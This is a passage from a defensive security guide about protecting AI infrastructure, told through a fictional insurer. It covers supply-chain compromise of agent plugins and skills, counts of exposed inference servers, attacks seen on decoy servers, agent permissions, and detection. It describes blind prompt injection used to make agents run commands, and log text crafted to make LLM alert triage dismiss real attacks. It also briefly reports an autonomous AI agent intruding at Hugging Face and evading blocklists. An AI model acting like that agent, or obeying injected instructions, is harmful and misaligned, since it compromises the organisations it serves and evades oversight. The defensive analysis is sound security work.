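Security fixes are usually exempt from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates automatically, skip the wait for these fixes by default. Marlpit's rule is slightly stricter. An engineer may install a newer release early if a published security advisory names it as the fix for a flaw that affects Marlpit. Release notes aren't sufficient, because an attacker who controls a release can write anything in them. The exemption covers only the release named in the advisory, and a second engineer compares that package with the project's public source code. In October, this comparison would have revealed the malware, which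 was absent from the official source code for version 1.107.0, according to IT-Administrator.

The installer settings cover only Python packages. Marlpit therefore copies container images and npm packages into its own registry after three days, and its servers can download only from that registry.

### MCP servers, skills and coding assistants

An agent extension can do everything a malicious package can, and may also read prompts or influence what the agent does. Extensions include MCP servers, plugins and skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads before a certain type of task. Coding assistants also have configuration files, which can specify tools to connect to and commands to run at startup.

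SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes how an attacker published three malicious versions of a plugin that gives OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a long-term memory. The malware stole credentials and exposed users' prompts to the attacker, including any passwords typed into them. It ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and again whenever a user's prompt made the plugin look something up, so disabling install scripts would not have stopped it.

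The three releases came from an account that had previously published genuine versions, but they lacked the usual record of the source code they were built from. A buyer who required that record would have refused all three.

Malware can also use a harmless assistant to run itself. The worm that spread through TanStack's packages in May added startup commands to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and to the editor Visual Studio Code, so that its credential stealer ran every time a developer opened either program. Removing the infected package would have left these commands in place, so a clean-up has to include the configuration files. These cases show that attackers use this route, but not how often they do.

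The package controls also apply to extensions that run on a company's own machines. If an MCP server is installed as a package, the company can fix its version, check its hash and wait a set period before adopting a new release. The configuration file must name the fixed version, because a command that fetches the newest one at every start undoes the other precautions.

A company can't hash an MCP server that someone else runs, and the operator can change it at any time. But the company can save the tool descriptions it approved and compare them with the server's current ones each time the agent connects. The descriptions go into the agent's prompt, so an altered one could contain a prompt injection even if the tool still worked as before. This comparison would not reveal a change in what the tool does with the data it receives.

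A person needs to read each skill before installation, because scanners that look for malicious programs can miss harmful instructions written in plain language. For example, a skill that tells an agent to copy customer letters to an outside address may contain no code. Waiting three days before installation helps less for the same reason, unless other users happen to read the instructions and object.

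Marlpit set these rules:

| Extension | What Marlpit approves | When it checks again |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server on its own machines | Exact version and hash, after three days | Every update |
| MCP server run by a supplier | Tool descriptions and the data each tool may receive | Every connection; the agent stops if a description has changed |
| Skill | The full text and any scripts, read by two people | Every change; agents load only the company's copy |
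| Coding-assistant configuration | Startup commands, connected tools and permissions | Every time the assistant starts |

When the security team first checked developers' laptops against these rules, it found 31 extensions on 12 machines. Nine downloaded their newest version every time they started, and the team fixed those in an afternoon. Another was an MCP server that let a coding assistant search the claims database. A developer had connected it using her own login, which also had permission to change payments.

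## Restricting access to AI servers and credentials

The MCP server on the developer's laptop would have been dangerous even without a flaw in its code, because a hidden instruction in a document the coding assistant read could also have made the assistant use her login. Marlpit next had to limit who could reach each AI system and what each system could reach. Its security team started with servers that anyone on the internet could contact.

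### How many AI services are open

Ollama, a popular inference server for open-weight models, has no built-in login. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough independent count of Ollama servers open to the internet. Every day for a year, the researchers, from Nankai University in China, tried Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address and counted the addresses that responded as Ollama does. The number rose from 10,473 on 14 February 2025 to 16,059 on 13 February 2026.

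Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses. About a quarter appeared on only one day, while 10.3% appeared on at least 90. One server can have several addresses over a year, so the yearly total probably overstates the number of servers. This may also explain an industry figure of more than 175,000 that Xu and colleagues cite.

Other counts used less direct methods. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which may list servers that have since gone offline. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a lower figure for the month in which the Nankai study ended. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports a Shodan search by the security company Wiz. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports a count by Mysterium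 VPN, which sells private network connections.

For The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security company Intruder took server names from the public logs that record new encryption certificates. Anyone can read these logs, so a server isn't hidden just because its owner never published its address. MCP servers are harder to find because they use no fixed port. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources to find them, including the certificate logs, package registries and MCP directories.

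| Service | Who counted, and when | Number | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Xu and colleagues, 13 February 2026 | 16,059 | None built in |
| Ollama | LeakIX, February 2026 | About 12,000 | None built in |
| Ollama | insecurestack, April 2026 | About 25,000 | None built in |
| LiteLLM gateways | Wiz, February 2026, in The Hacker News | 3,074 | 294 accepted the example key, including 191 with no key set |
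| Various AI endpoints | Mysterium VPN, September 2026, in Paganini | 36,769 | 2% had an HTTP login |
| Various services | Intruder, May 2026, in The Hacker News | 1 million | Many had none |
| MCP servers | *Exposed by Design*, July 2026 | 640 | Not counted here |

Decoys can inflate counts of AI servers. Wiz searched for LiteLLM again in August and found more than 85,000 gateways, but believes most were decoys or test systems. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment that disguised a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, as a powerful server running five AI programs. Voice&Data gives no method for TrendAI's count of 23,000 LiteLLM gateways, so it is unclear how many of those were decoys.

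The login figures aren't directly comparable either. About nine in ten gateways in Wiz's February sample rejected the example key, whereas Mysterium VPN found a login on only one endpoint in fifty. Mysterium may not have counted an application's own login page as an HTTP login, so its figure could overstate how many endpoints are unprotected. The Nankai count is the strongest evidence, but it covers only Ollama on its default port. It supports a figure in the low tens of thousands for open Ollama servers, but no reliable total exists for AI services as a whole.

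### What attackers do to an open server

Wiz also ran decoys, which imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, the document database ChromaDB and several tools for building agents, including Flowise, LangChain and Langflow. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes three patterns in the attacks on these decoys.

In the first, attackers targeted the part of LiteLLM that connects to MCP servers. One flaw, CVE-2026-59822, made the gateway accept any token, even a single character, as a login to its MCP tools. Attackers also used CVE-2026-42271, the flaw in the function for testing MCP servers, to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their script responded as a real MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed. It then deleted its installation files and left the miner running.

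The second pattern was blind prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see the agent's reply. Attackers sent prompts meant to make an agent run a command that looked up a domain they controlled. When the lookup arrived, they knew the agent had run the command, and they then sent instructions to fetch a miner. Wiz didn't capture the original prompts but inferred their likely form from the commands that ran and from published techniques.

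Third, once inside, intruders took the master key from the running gateway's memory, searched for LiteLLM's configuration files, and asked the models to identify themselves. The answers help a thief decide whether an account is worth abusing. One intruder hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

Decoys provide good evidence of which methods attackers use and when they start using them. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys recorded an attack exploiting CVE-2026-59822 one day before its public CVE entry appeared. But Wiz's decoys, like AWS's, can't measure break-ins at real companies or show what an intruder would have done with real customer records. Skilled attackers may also recognise and avoid them.

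Wiz gives no number of attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys run by the security company GreyNoise. Such numbers can mislead because a few sources can inflate them. In this case, two internet addresses accounted for tens of thousands of attempts.

Fewer publications document real victims. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that Cybernews researchers found 98 servers running OpenWebUI, a web interface for language models, without requiring a login. Attackers had compromised 45 of them and installed cryptominers and credential-stealing malware. The sample is small and contains only unprotected servers, but it confirms that the attacks seen on decoys also succeed against real deployments.

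### Closing public access and requiring a login

Removing a server from the public internet has the largest effect because it protects the server even if the software has an undiscovered flaw. It would have kept outsiders from sending any of the requests that Wiz recorded, but outsiders can still hide instructions in a document that the company later feeds to an agent.

Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but owners usually expose it later, often by accident. The standard command for running it in Docker, a tool for packaging programs, opens it on all the machine's network addresses, and many tutorials recommend a setting that does the same. Xu and colleagues advise owners to keep Ollama on a private address and block its port at the firewall. They also suggest that hosting companies warn customers, since ten providers accounted for 47% of their observations.

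Marlpit's gateway had a public address so that staff could work from home. Marlpit moved the gateway behind its virtual private network. It also scans its public addresses from outside every week, because one cloud setting can expose a server that looks private to the engineer who manages it. The first scan found that the test inference server answered requests from anyone.

A login comes second because it protects a server only if the login check works, and CVE-2026-59822 was a flaw in such a check. Ollama's maintainers have declined several code contributions that would add a login. According to LeakIX, they argue that companies use many login systems and should put a proxy, a program that checks each visitor before passing on the request, in front of Ollama. This keeps Ollama simple but leaves anyone who doesn't set up a proxy unprotected.

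LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's password, and setting it also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without a master key treated every visitor as an administrator. LiteLLM's security policy excludes set-up mistakes like this, so a scanner that looks only for CVEs may not report them. Marlpit instead sends its gateway one request with no key and another with the manual's example key, and checks that the gateway refuses both.

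Open registration can make a login worthless. Cybernews found more than 2,000 OpenWebUI servers that let anyone create an account.

### Limiting keys and identities

When several teams share one key, a company can't cut off a thief without cutting off every team, and its logs don't show which team's copy the thief used. Marlpit already gave each of its 14 applications a virtual key with a spending limit. It now also restricts each key to the models its application uses and replaces the key every 30 days.

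These limits work only if the gateway enforces them. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway. The Hacker News (2026) adds that administrators can run code there by design, since LiteLLM lets them register MCP servers that it starts as programs on its own machine. The patches for the chain don't remove this feature, so a company should give administrator access only to people it would trust with the whole server, which at Marlpit means two engineers.

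The provider keys belong in a secrets store, a service that encrypts them, releases them only to approved programs and records each request. Marlpit had kept them in a configuration file, where anyone with the file or a backup of it could read them. A store also makes keys easy to replace. It can't hide them from an intruder who controls the gateway, because the gateway needs them in readable form to call the providers.

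An intruder can sometimes steal a key without reading the memory. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attempts to make the gateway send a stored key to the attacker's server as part of a connection test. In Zenity's trials, this worked if the gateway had no master key or still used the example one.

Credentials also leak through prompts. Between July and November 2026, the researcher HD Moore put about two million unique decoy credentials into normal-looking requests to AI services. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* reports that someone misused them in three cases, although the companies involved claimed not to store customers' data. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers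 stole prompts from three companies that host models. Three cases in two million is a low rate, but one working password may be enough for an attacker to get in. Marlpit's gateway now removes anything that looks like a key or password before a prompt leaves the company.

Each service also needs its own cloud identity with the fewest possible permissions. A program on a cloud machine can usually get temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address. Wiz showed that an administrator of the LiteLLM gateway could point one of its forwarding routes at this address and read the credentials it returned. A newer version of the metadata service, meant to block such attacks, did not stop this one.

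According to The Hacker News' article on the example key, there are no reports of anyone doing this to a real company. There is no fix, because LiteLLM trusts its administrators, but a company can make the stolen credentials less useful by giving each tool its own narrow credentials instead of broad cloud access, as TrendAI recommends. Marlpit's claims-lookup tool now has an identity that can only read claims, and the gateway's identity can no longer read them.

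### Blocking unneeded egress

An inference server that answers staff questions has little reason to send traffic out to the internet (egress), but most attacks on Wiz's decoys relied on such traffic to download a cryptocurrency miner or report back to the attacker. One of the two campaigns GreyNoise observed tried to make servers connect to an outside machine.

Marlpit's gateway may contact only its two outside providers, the self-hosted model, its database and the secrets store. The self-hosted model has no internet access, and it no longer needs its download token because the build pipeline delivers the signed files.

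A firewall rule that blocks web traffic may not stop blind prompt injection, because the agent's machine may still send a lookup for an attacker's domain name to the company's name server, which forwards it. Marlpit's name server therefore answers these machines only for approved domain names. An intruder could still use their own account with an approved provider to receive stolen data, so limits on outbound traffic make theft harder but don't rule it out.

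### Isolating workers that open untrusted files

Some programs have to open files that strangers made. Marlpit's assistant extracts text from customers' PDFs, and its data scientists load downloaded models and datasets. A flaw in the program that reads a file can let the file's author run code, so that program should have no access to anything worth stealing. Marlpit gives each document to a new worker that has no credentials or network connection and a limited amount of time and memory. The system deletes the worker after it returns the plain text. This protects only against malicious code, because any prompt injection in the document can remain in the extracted text.

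Many companies run such workers in containers, which give each program its own files but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up containers, can let a program escape its container. Machines with accelerators need more of this software, such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, and rated its severity 9.0 out of 10. Part of the toolkit runs with high privileges on the host while a container starts, and a malicious container could make it run an attacker's code there. On a machine shared by several customers, the attacker could then have reached the other customers' models and data.

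TrendAI has also demonstrated an escape from Docker Desktop on Windows, which matters for developers' laptops. A virtual machine has its own kernel and provides a stronger barrier than a container, but runs somewhat slower. Marlpit tests downloaded models in a virtual machine with a dedicated GPU. Programs that share a GPU also share its memory, so one program may be able to read data left by another if nothing clears the memory between jobs.

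Containers can also fail to separate users of the same application, even when they separate applications from one another. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 public applications on three model hubs (Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope). They checked for known weaknesses in the separation between applications and found none. But requests from different users of the same application could share a container, and none of the hubs automatically deleted temporary files between sessions. An attacker who broke into an application through its input could therefore stay in the container and collect the next user's data.

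The hubs also let applications connect to any outside address over the usual web ports. On Hugging Face, any user could read a public application's logs, even though the site showed the log button only to the application's developer. The researchers' scanning tool flagged 936 applications that followed the official advice on storing secrets but might have printed them in those logs. It also found 1,442 possible flaws that could let users run commands, and 27 applications that contained backdoors.

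The first two figures consist mostly of candidates from an automated search, although the researchers confirmed many of the leaks in a sample they checked by hand. The study gives Marlpit a reason to use a new worker for each document, instead of one long-running container for all customers, and to keep passwords out of its logs.

### Setting limits for agents

An agent combines these risks because an outsider may be able to give it instructions that it carries out with the company's permissions. Intruder found more than 90 agent-building systems open to the internet, in sectors including government and finance. One of them, running Flowise, hid the values of its stored passwords, but this gave little protection because a visitor could still have used the tools connected to them without logging in.

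Marlpit first decided which tools the assistant needs. It kept the claims lookup, which accepts only a claim number, and removed a general database query tool that a developer had added for testing, so that tool needed no further rules.

The next decision was whose permissions the tools should use. With its own identity, the lookup tool could read every claim, so a handler could use the assistant to see records that the claims system would block. The assistant now passes the tool a short-lived token for the handler asking the question. The tool checks that this handler may see the claim, and by default returns only the claim the handler has open. If a repair estimate contains hidden instructions to fetch another customer's record, the tool rejects the request, whatever the model outputs. Broader designs for containing prompt injection build on the same principle.

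Approval is for actions that someone may legitimately need but that would be costly or impossible to reverse.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search policies and guidance | Automatic | Staff can already read them |
| Read the open claim | Automatic, with the handler's permissions | The task requires it |
| Read another claim | Handler approves | Sometimes needed to check for duplicate claims |
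| Draft a letter | Automatic | Nothing leaves the company |
| Send a letter | Handler approves | Nobody can recall it |
| Change a payment | No tool | Handlers use the claims system |
| Run commands | No tool | The assistant has no use for them |

The approval window shows the recipient and the full text of the letter, taken directly from the tool call. Marlpit chose not to let the model summarise the action, because text that had misled the model could also distort the summary. In a trial, the team required approval for every lookup, and handlers soon clicked "approve" without reading. Limiting approvals to the two actions above cut them from about 40 to three per handler per day.

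### Marlpit's access before and after

| Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contact the gateway | Anyone on the internet | Marlpit's applications and staff on its private network |
| Test inference server | Public address, no login | Private address, login through a proxy |
| Claims-lookup tool | The gateway's cloud identity | Its own read-only identity, limited by the handler's permissions |
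| Document reading | On the assistant's server, beside its passwords | A new worker for each document, without credentials or a network |
| Gateway's egress | Any address | Five approved destinations |
| Developer's database search | Her own login, which could change payments | Read-only access to a test database with invented customers |

The team then counted how many credentials an intruder could take from the gateway and how many of those would work from outside Marlpit's network.

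| Credential | Number on the gateway | Usable outside, before | Usable outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider API keys | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Master key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Virtual keys | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Database password | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway's cloud identity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 1 |

The gateway still holds 19 credentials because it needs all of them to work. The master key and the virtual keys are useless to someone who can't contact the gateway, and a cloud rule now rejects the gateway's identity when it is used from any other network. One model provider lets Marlpit restrict its key to the company's own addresses. The other doesn't, so Marlpit set a monthly spending cap with that provider, which applies even if a thief bypasses the gateway. An intruder on the gateway can still use all 19 credentials.

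## Detecting an intrusion

An intruder who reaches Marlpit's gateway can use its credentials until somebody notices. The assistant would probably keep answering questions as usual during a break-in, so staff who use it are unlikely to notice the intruder. Marlpit therefore has to look for intruders in its records. It had to choose what to record, which events should raise an alarm, and who would respond.

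### What to record

| Record | Question it answers | Event worth checking at Marlpit |
|---|---|---|
| Process starts | Which program ran, and what started it? | The inference server starts a program it has never started before |
| Changes to application files | Is this still the software we installed? | Someone edits the gateway's start-up code |
| Network connections and name lookups | Which machine contacted which address? | The gateway looks up an unapproved domain |
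| Cloud and cluster audit logs | Which identity asked for what, from where, and did it succeed? | The lookup tool's identity tries to list the company's storage |
| Secret reads | Who fetched which key, and when? | A provider key leaves the secrets store when no server is restarting |
| Gateway requests | Which application used which model? | A virtual key asks for a model its application never uses |
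| Agents' tool calls | What did the agent do, for whom, and after reading which documents? | The assistant requests a claim that the handler doesn't have open |

A cluster is a group of machines that run containers together, usually controlled by a program called Kubernetes. The cluster's audit log records requests to that program, such as to read a password or start a container.

An intruder who controls a server can delete its logs, so each of Marlpit's machines sends its records to a central store within seconds. The machines can add records to this store but can't change existing ones. An alarm sounds if a machine stops sending records.

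The gateway used to keep thirty days of prompts and answers, which would have given an intruder customers' medical details. Marlpit now deletes the text after seven days. It keeps a short entry for each request for a year, with the virtual key, the model, the number of tokens and the outcome. For each tool call, it also records the arguments, the handler's name and the identifiers of the retrieved documents. If a customer's letter misleads the assistant, the team can trace the tool call back to the letter. The program that runs the tool writes the tool call record, because a misled model might describe its actions wrongly.

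No single record shows everything an intruder does. For example, the secrets store logs every key it hands out, but not whether someone later copies a key from the gateway's memory. In *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, the security vendor Darktrace describes an investigation that ran into this problem. In June 2026, it noticed that a customer's LiteLLM gateway was contacting a cryptocurrency mining service. Network records showed many outside attempts to log in to the machine, then a 3.42-megabyte download, then the mining traffic. Darktrace had no logs from the machine itself, so it couldn't confirm whether any login had succeeded or how the miner had started.

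### Checking coverage against ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes two catalogues that help a company find gaps in its monitoring. ATT&CK describes attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems. In both, a tactic is an attacker's goal, such as obtaining credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

ATT&CK's section on company networks contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). It also lists 106 types of record, including process starts and network connections, and 1,770 analytics, which describe what to look for in those records. A company can therefore look up which records it would need to detect a given technique.

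*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. A new filter separates mature techniques from emerging ones, which helps a small security team decide where to start. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also used ATLAS to map attacks on the OpenClaw agent and identify the techniques that attackers rely on most. A rule that detects one of these techniques should catch many different attacks.

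Marlpit picked 30 techniques that could affect its three systems. It was collecting the necessary records for 24 of them and had written rules for 15, but had tested only four of the rules. A chart of all 15 rules would have been falsely reassuring, because nobody knew whether the other 11 worked.

### Three break-ins, step by step

In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three AI systems. One was a LiteLLM gateway. Another ran RAGFlow, which searches documents and passes relevant passages to a model, much as Marlpit's assistant does. The third ran Kestra, which carries out automated sequences of tasks called workflows. The table lists the events in order, with the first one a defender could have noticed in bold.

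| Step | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **The gateway starts a shell and Python** | **The server contacts an address supplied by the attacker** | **A workflow starts a shell** |
| 2 | They collect keys and passwords from the gateway's settings and send them out | Several days later, the attacker's code runs inside the server | A second shell reads the settings of other containers, which can include passwords |
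| 3 | The intruder installs a disguised program and prepares the machine for mining | The code adds a hidden file that loads whenever RAGFlow starts | The intruder installs a cryptocurrency miner |
| 4 | The intruder copies provider settings and virtual keys from the gateway's database | The hidden file captures provider keys as staff enter them | Another workflow collects data and saves it in Kestra's own storage |
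| 5 | The intruder adds a login key and scheduled jobs to keep access | The hidden file sends the keys to the attacker | |

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. A gateway that only passes requests to models doesn't need one, so this was a strong signal. It came before any credentials had left the machine. Some companies let LiteLLM start MCP servers as programs on the same machine, and they would have to list the programs they expect. Marlpit's gateway starts none, so any new program there raises an alarm.

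Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder probably got in by exploiting the exposed gateway, and says the evidence is consistent with the two vulnerabilities described earlier.

Defenders had the longest warning in the RAGFlow case. The server's first contact with the attacker's address was probably a test of whether the attacker could make it send requests. This contact started no new program, so a defender who recorded only process starts would have missed it. Investigating the unfamiliar address would have given a defender several days to act. Microsoft again has high confidence that the intruder probably entered through the exposed application, but low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, allowed the attacker's code to run. The code ran inside RAGFlow's own process, where the monitoring software couldn't identify which part of the application had executed it.

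Kestra is harder to monitor because workflows often start shells for good reasons. A rule that flags every shell would produce constant false alarms. A rule that flags a shell reading other containers' settings would be more useful but would fire one step later. If Kestra logged who created each workflow, an entry with no known user would have been an even earlier sign. Microsoft writes in its account of the case that it has high confidence that the intruder probably exploited CVE-2026-49869, which let outsiders bypass the login. In its summary table, however, Microsoft says only that the intruder probably exploited the exposed system and that this vulnerability is relevant.

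### Why behaviour is a steadier signal than a list of addresses

Microsoft published the internet addresses used in these attacks, and a company can search its old logs for them. Such a list is much less useful against the next attack, because it includes an address only after someone has been attacked and reported it. Attackers can easily change addresses. They can also use ordinary public websites, which a company may be unable to block without interrupting its own work.

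An intruder has fewer ways to avoid the actions that make a break-in worthwhile than to change how it communicates. Elastic, which sells software for collecting logs and detecting attacks, bases this argument on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by an autonomous AI agent. The agent kept moving its communications between public services, so a fixed list of those services would soon have been out of date. Elastic matched the stages of the attack to four outcomes that its rules are written to detect. The last column of the table below shows how Marlpit applied them.

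| Outcome | Record needed | Marlpit's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A server program starts a shell, a downloader or a decoding tool | Process starts | Any shell on the gateway or the inference server |
| A program collects credentials from settings or files | Process starts and file access | Any program except the gateway reads the gateway's settings |
| Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way | Cloud and cluster audit logs | Any request by the gateway's identity from another machine, or to list permissions or secrets |
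| A new program or an AI tool contacts an unfamiliar address | Network connections and name lookups | Any attempt to reach an address outside the gateway's five approved destinations |

Elastic worked from public accounts and replayed the attack with mock data. It had no access to Hugging Face's records for comparison, and it doesn't claim to cover every variation. The mapping shows that defenders can write a rule for each stage, but it isn't independent evidence that Elastic's rules would have caught the agent.

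Marlpit's existing access limits make these rules much easier to write. When the gateway could contact any address, the team would have had to decide which ones were suspicious. Now the firewall blocks all but the five approved addresses, and each blocked attempt is a reason to investigate. Any attempt to use the network by the workers that read customers' documents is also a reason to investigate, because they should never try to use it.

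Intrusions are harder to detect on developers' laptops because coding assistants routinely start shells and download packages. Elastic advises against exempting an approved assistant from every rule, because a hijacked one would look like an approved program. It recommends silencing alerts only for the assistant's routine activity and keeping those for credential access, persistent changes and connections to unusual addresses.

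Watching for these four outcomes would still miss some attacks. If a hidden instruction in a repair estimate made Marlpit's assistant misuse the claims lookup, no shell would start and no unfamiliar address would appear. Marlpit therefore has a separate rule for tool calls, which raises an alarm when the lookup tool rejects three requests from the same conversation.

### Why most alarms are false

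Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that Marlpit's systems record 100,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious. A rule that catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will produce:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, or about 8%, are true. An analyst who has dismissed ten alerts in a row may not look closely at the eleventh.

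Marlpit could add a second signal that also catches 90% of malicious events but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On its own, this signal would be worse than the first. But if the two are independent, alerting only when both flag an event leaves 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 true alerts and 100 × 0.01 = 1 false alert.

Signals are rarely independent, because the same harmless activity can trigger several of them. An engineer repairing the gateway may open a shell, read the gateway's settings and download a tool within a few minutes. If 30% of the first signal's false alarms also triggered the second, instead of 1%, Marlpit would have 30 false alerts a day.

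| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Both signals, if independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Both signals, if 30% of false alarms coincide | 8.1 | 30 | 21% |

Requiring both signals also raises the number of missed events from 1 to 1.9. The team may still catch a break-in, because it usually produces many events and the team needs to detect only one of them early enough. But misses can share a cause too. If an intruder first stops the program that records process starts, every rule that depends on it fails at once.

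Microsoft recommends combining signals and treats a shell on a gateway as more serious if it also reads secrets and makes external connections. Elastic warns that attackers can more easily evade a rule requiring a particular sequence of events than one that detects a single outcome. Marlpit follows both recommendations by letting each signal raise an alert on its own and using combinations to decide which alert an analyst opens first.

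Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared detection methods in a simulated company network that produced about 415,000 events a day. Rules that matched one event at a time caught 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, these rules caught no attacks. A method that added up weak signals about the same person or machine, and gave less weight to rules that fired often, caught 63% within that limit.

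Linking related people, machines and programs further raised the share of attacks caught among those that crossed several systems, from 62% to 81%. Making these links requires a good inventory. When Canale removed the list of which device belonged to whom, false alarms rose by 64%.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation recorded every system and, in the main tests, every link between them. Detection also dropped for attacks that Canale had not considered when tuning the rules, from 97% to 30% for the best method. On a large set of real login records, Canale's methods detected the attackers only once within the permitted number of false alarms.

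### Sorting alerts with language models

An analyst spending ten minutes on each alert would take 18 hours to read 109 of them. A language model can process each one in seconds, gather related records and suggest whether to dismiss it. According to Elastic, language models that sorted alerts helped Hugging Face notice its intruder. The danger is that nobody may look again at an alert the model has dismissed.

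Some tests have produced excellent results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of one set of 100 alerts and 97.1% of another set of 35. The second set contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them. A program that dismissed every alert in that set would have been 86% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of detection when attacks are rare.

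*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a harder test. The model received one alert at a time and had to search the surrounding records for evidence, as an analyst would. The test used 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack, 225 of which were related to the attack. The model dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising its work.

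The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though an empty result may only mean that it searched for the wrong thing. With one approach, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when they found something. Asking the model to review its own answers made its decisions worse. In one of the approaches, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

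Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system with stricter rules for dismissing an alert. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

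The improvement probably comes more from how the first agent collects and records evidence than from the debate between agents. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught as many attacks as all three together, and the other two mainly reduced false alarms. The test was also narrow, since all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. AIDA missed four of the other five, but it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded attack.

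Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but a newer model did not solve the problem by itself. Canale found that Gemini 4 removed about 90% of false alarms but also dismissed 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the most serious alerts straight to an analyst and let the model dismiss others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Canale also improved the earlier stages so that most attacks produced several alerts. With these changes, the system detected 127 attacks in three simulations, and the model dismissed none of them. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks.

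| Test | Model and method | Attacks or attack alerts wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | GPT-5, both sets | 3 of 55 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1, best of five common methods | 91 of 225 |
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with AIDA | 7 of 225 |
| Canale | Gemini 4 without the policy | 12 of 39 |
| Canale | Gemini 4 with the policy and better earlier stages, first three simulations | 0 of 127 |

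An attacker can also write some of the text that the model reads, because logs record things that visitors choose, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that such text could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. Their strongest defence reduced the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

Canale's automated attacker revised its text after each failure and, within eight attempts, got Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to dismiss 56% of the attacks that the model had previously flagged. Gemini 4 did better, dismissing 17% within four attempts. The successful text gave plausible innocent explanations and no instructions, so telling the model to ignore instructions in the logs would not have helped. When Canale tested the attacker against the full system with the policy, the attacker failed to hide any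 of the seven attacks it targeted, because each had raised another alert that it couldn't influence.

Marlpit uses a language model to put alerts in order and draft a summary of each. The model can read logs but can't change anything. Alerts for the four outcomes always go to a person. The model may dismiss other alerts only if it cites a record that supports an innocent explanation, and an analyst checks one in twenty of those dismissals. The original records appear beside each summary, with text from outside the company in a different colour.

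### Testing whether an alert reaches someone in time

A detection rule can work correctly and still send its alert to a mailbox that nobody reads. To check whether anyone would see its alerts, Marlpit ran a test without warning the analysts on duty. An engineer opened a shell from the gateway's process, read a fake password placed there for the test and tried to contact an unfamiliar address that Marlpit owned. None of these actions could do harm. A manager who knew about the test stood by to stop the test if someone began shutting down systems unnecessarily.

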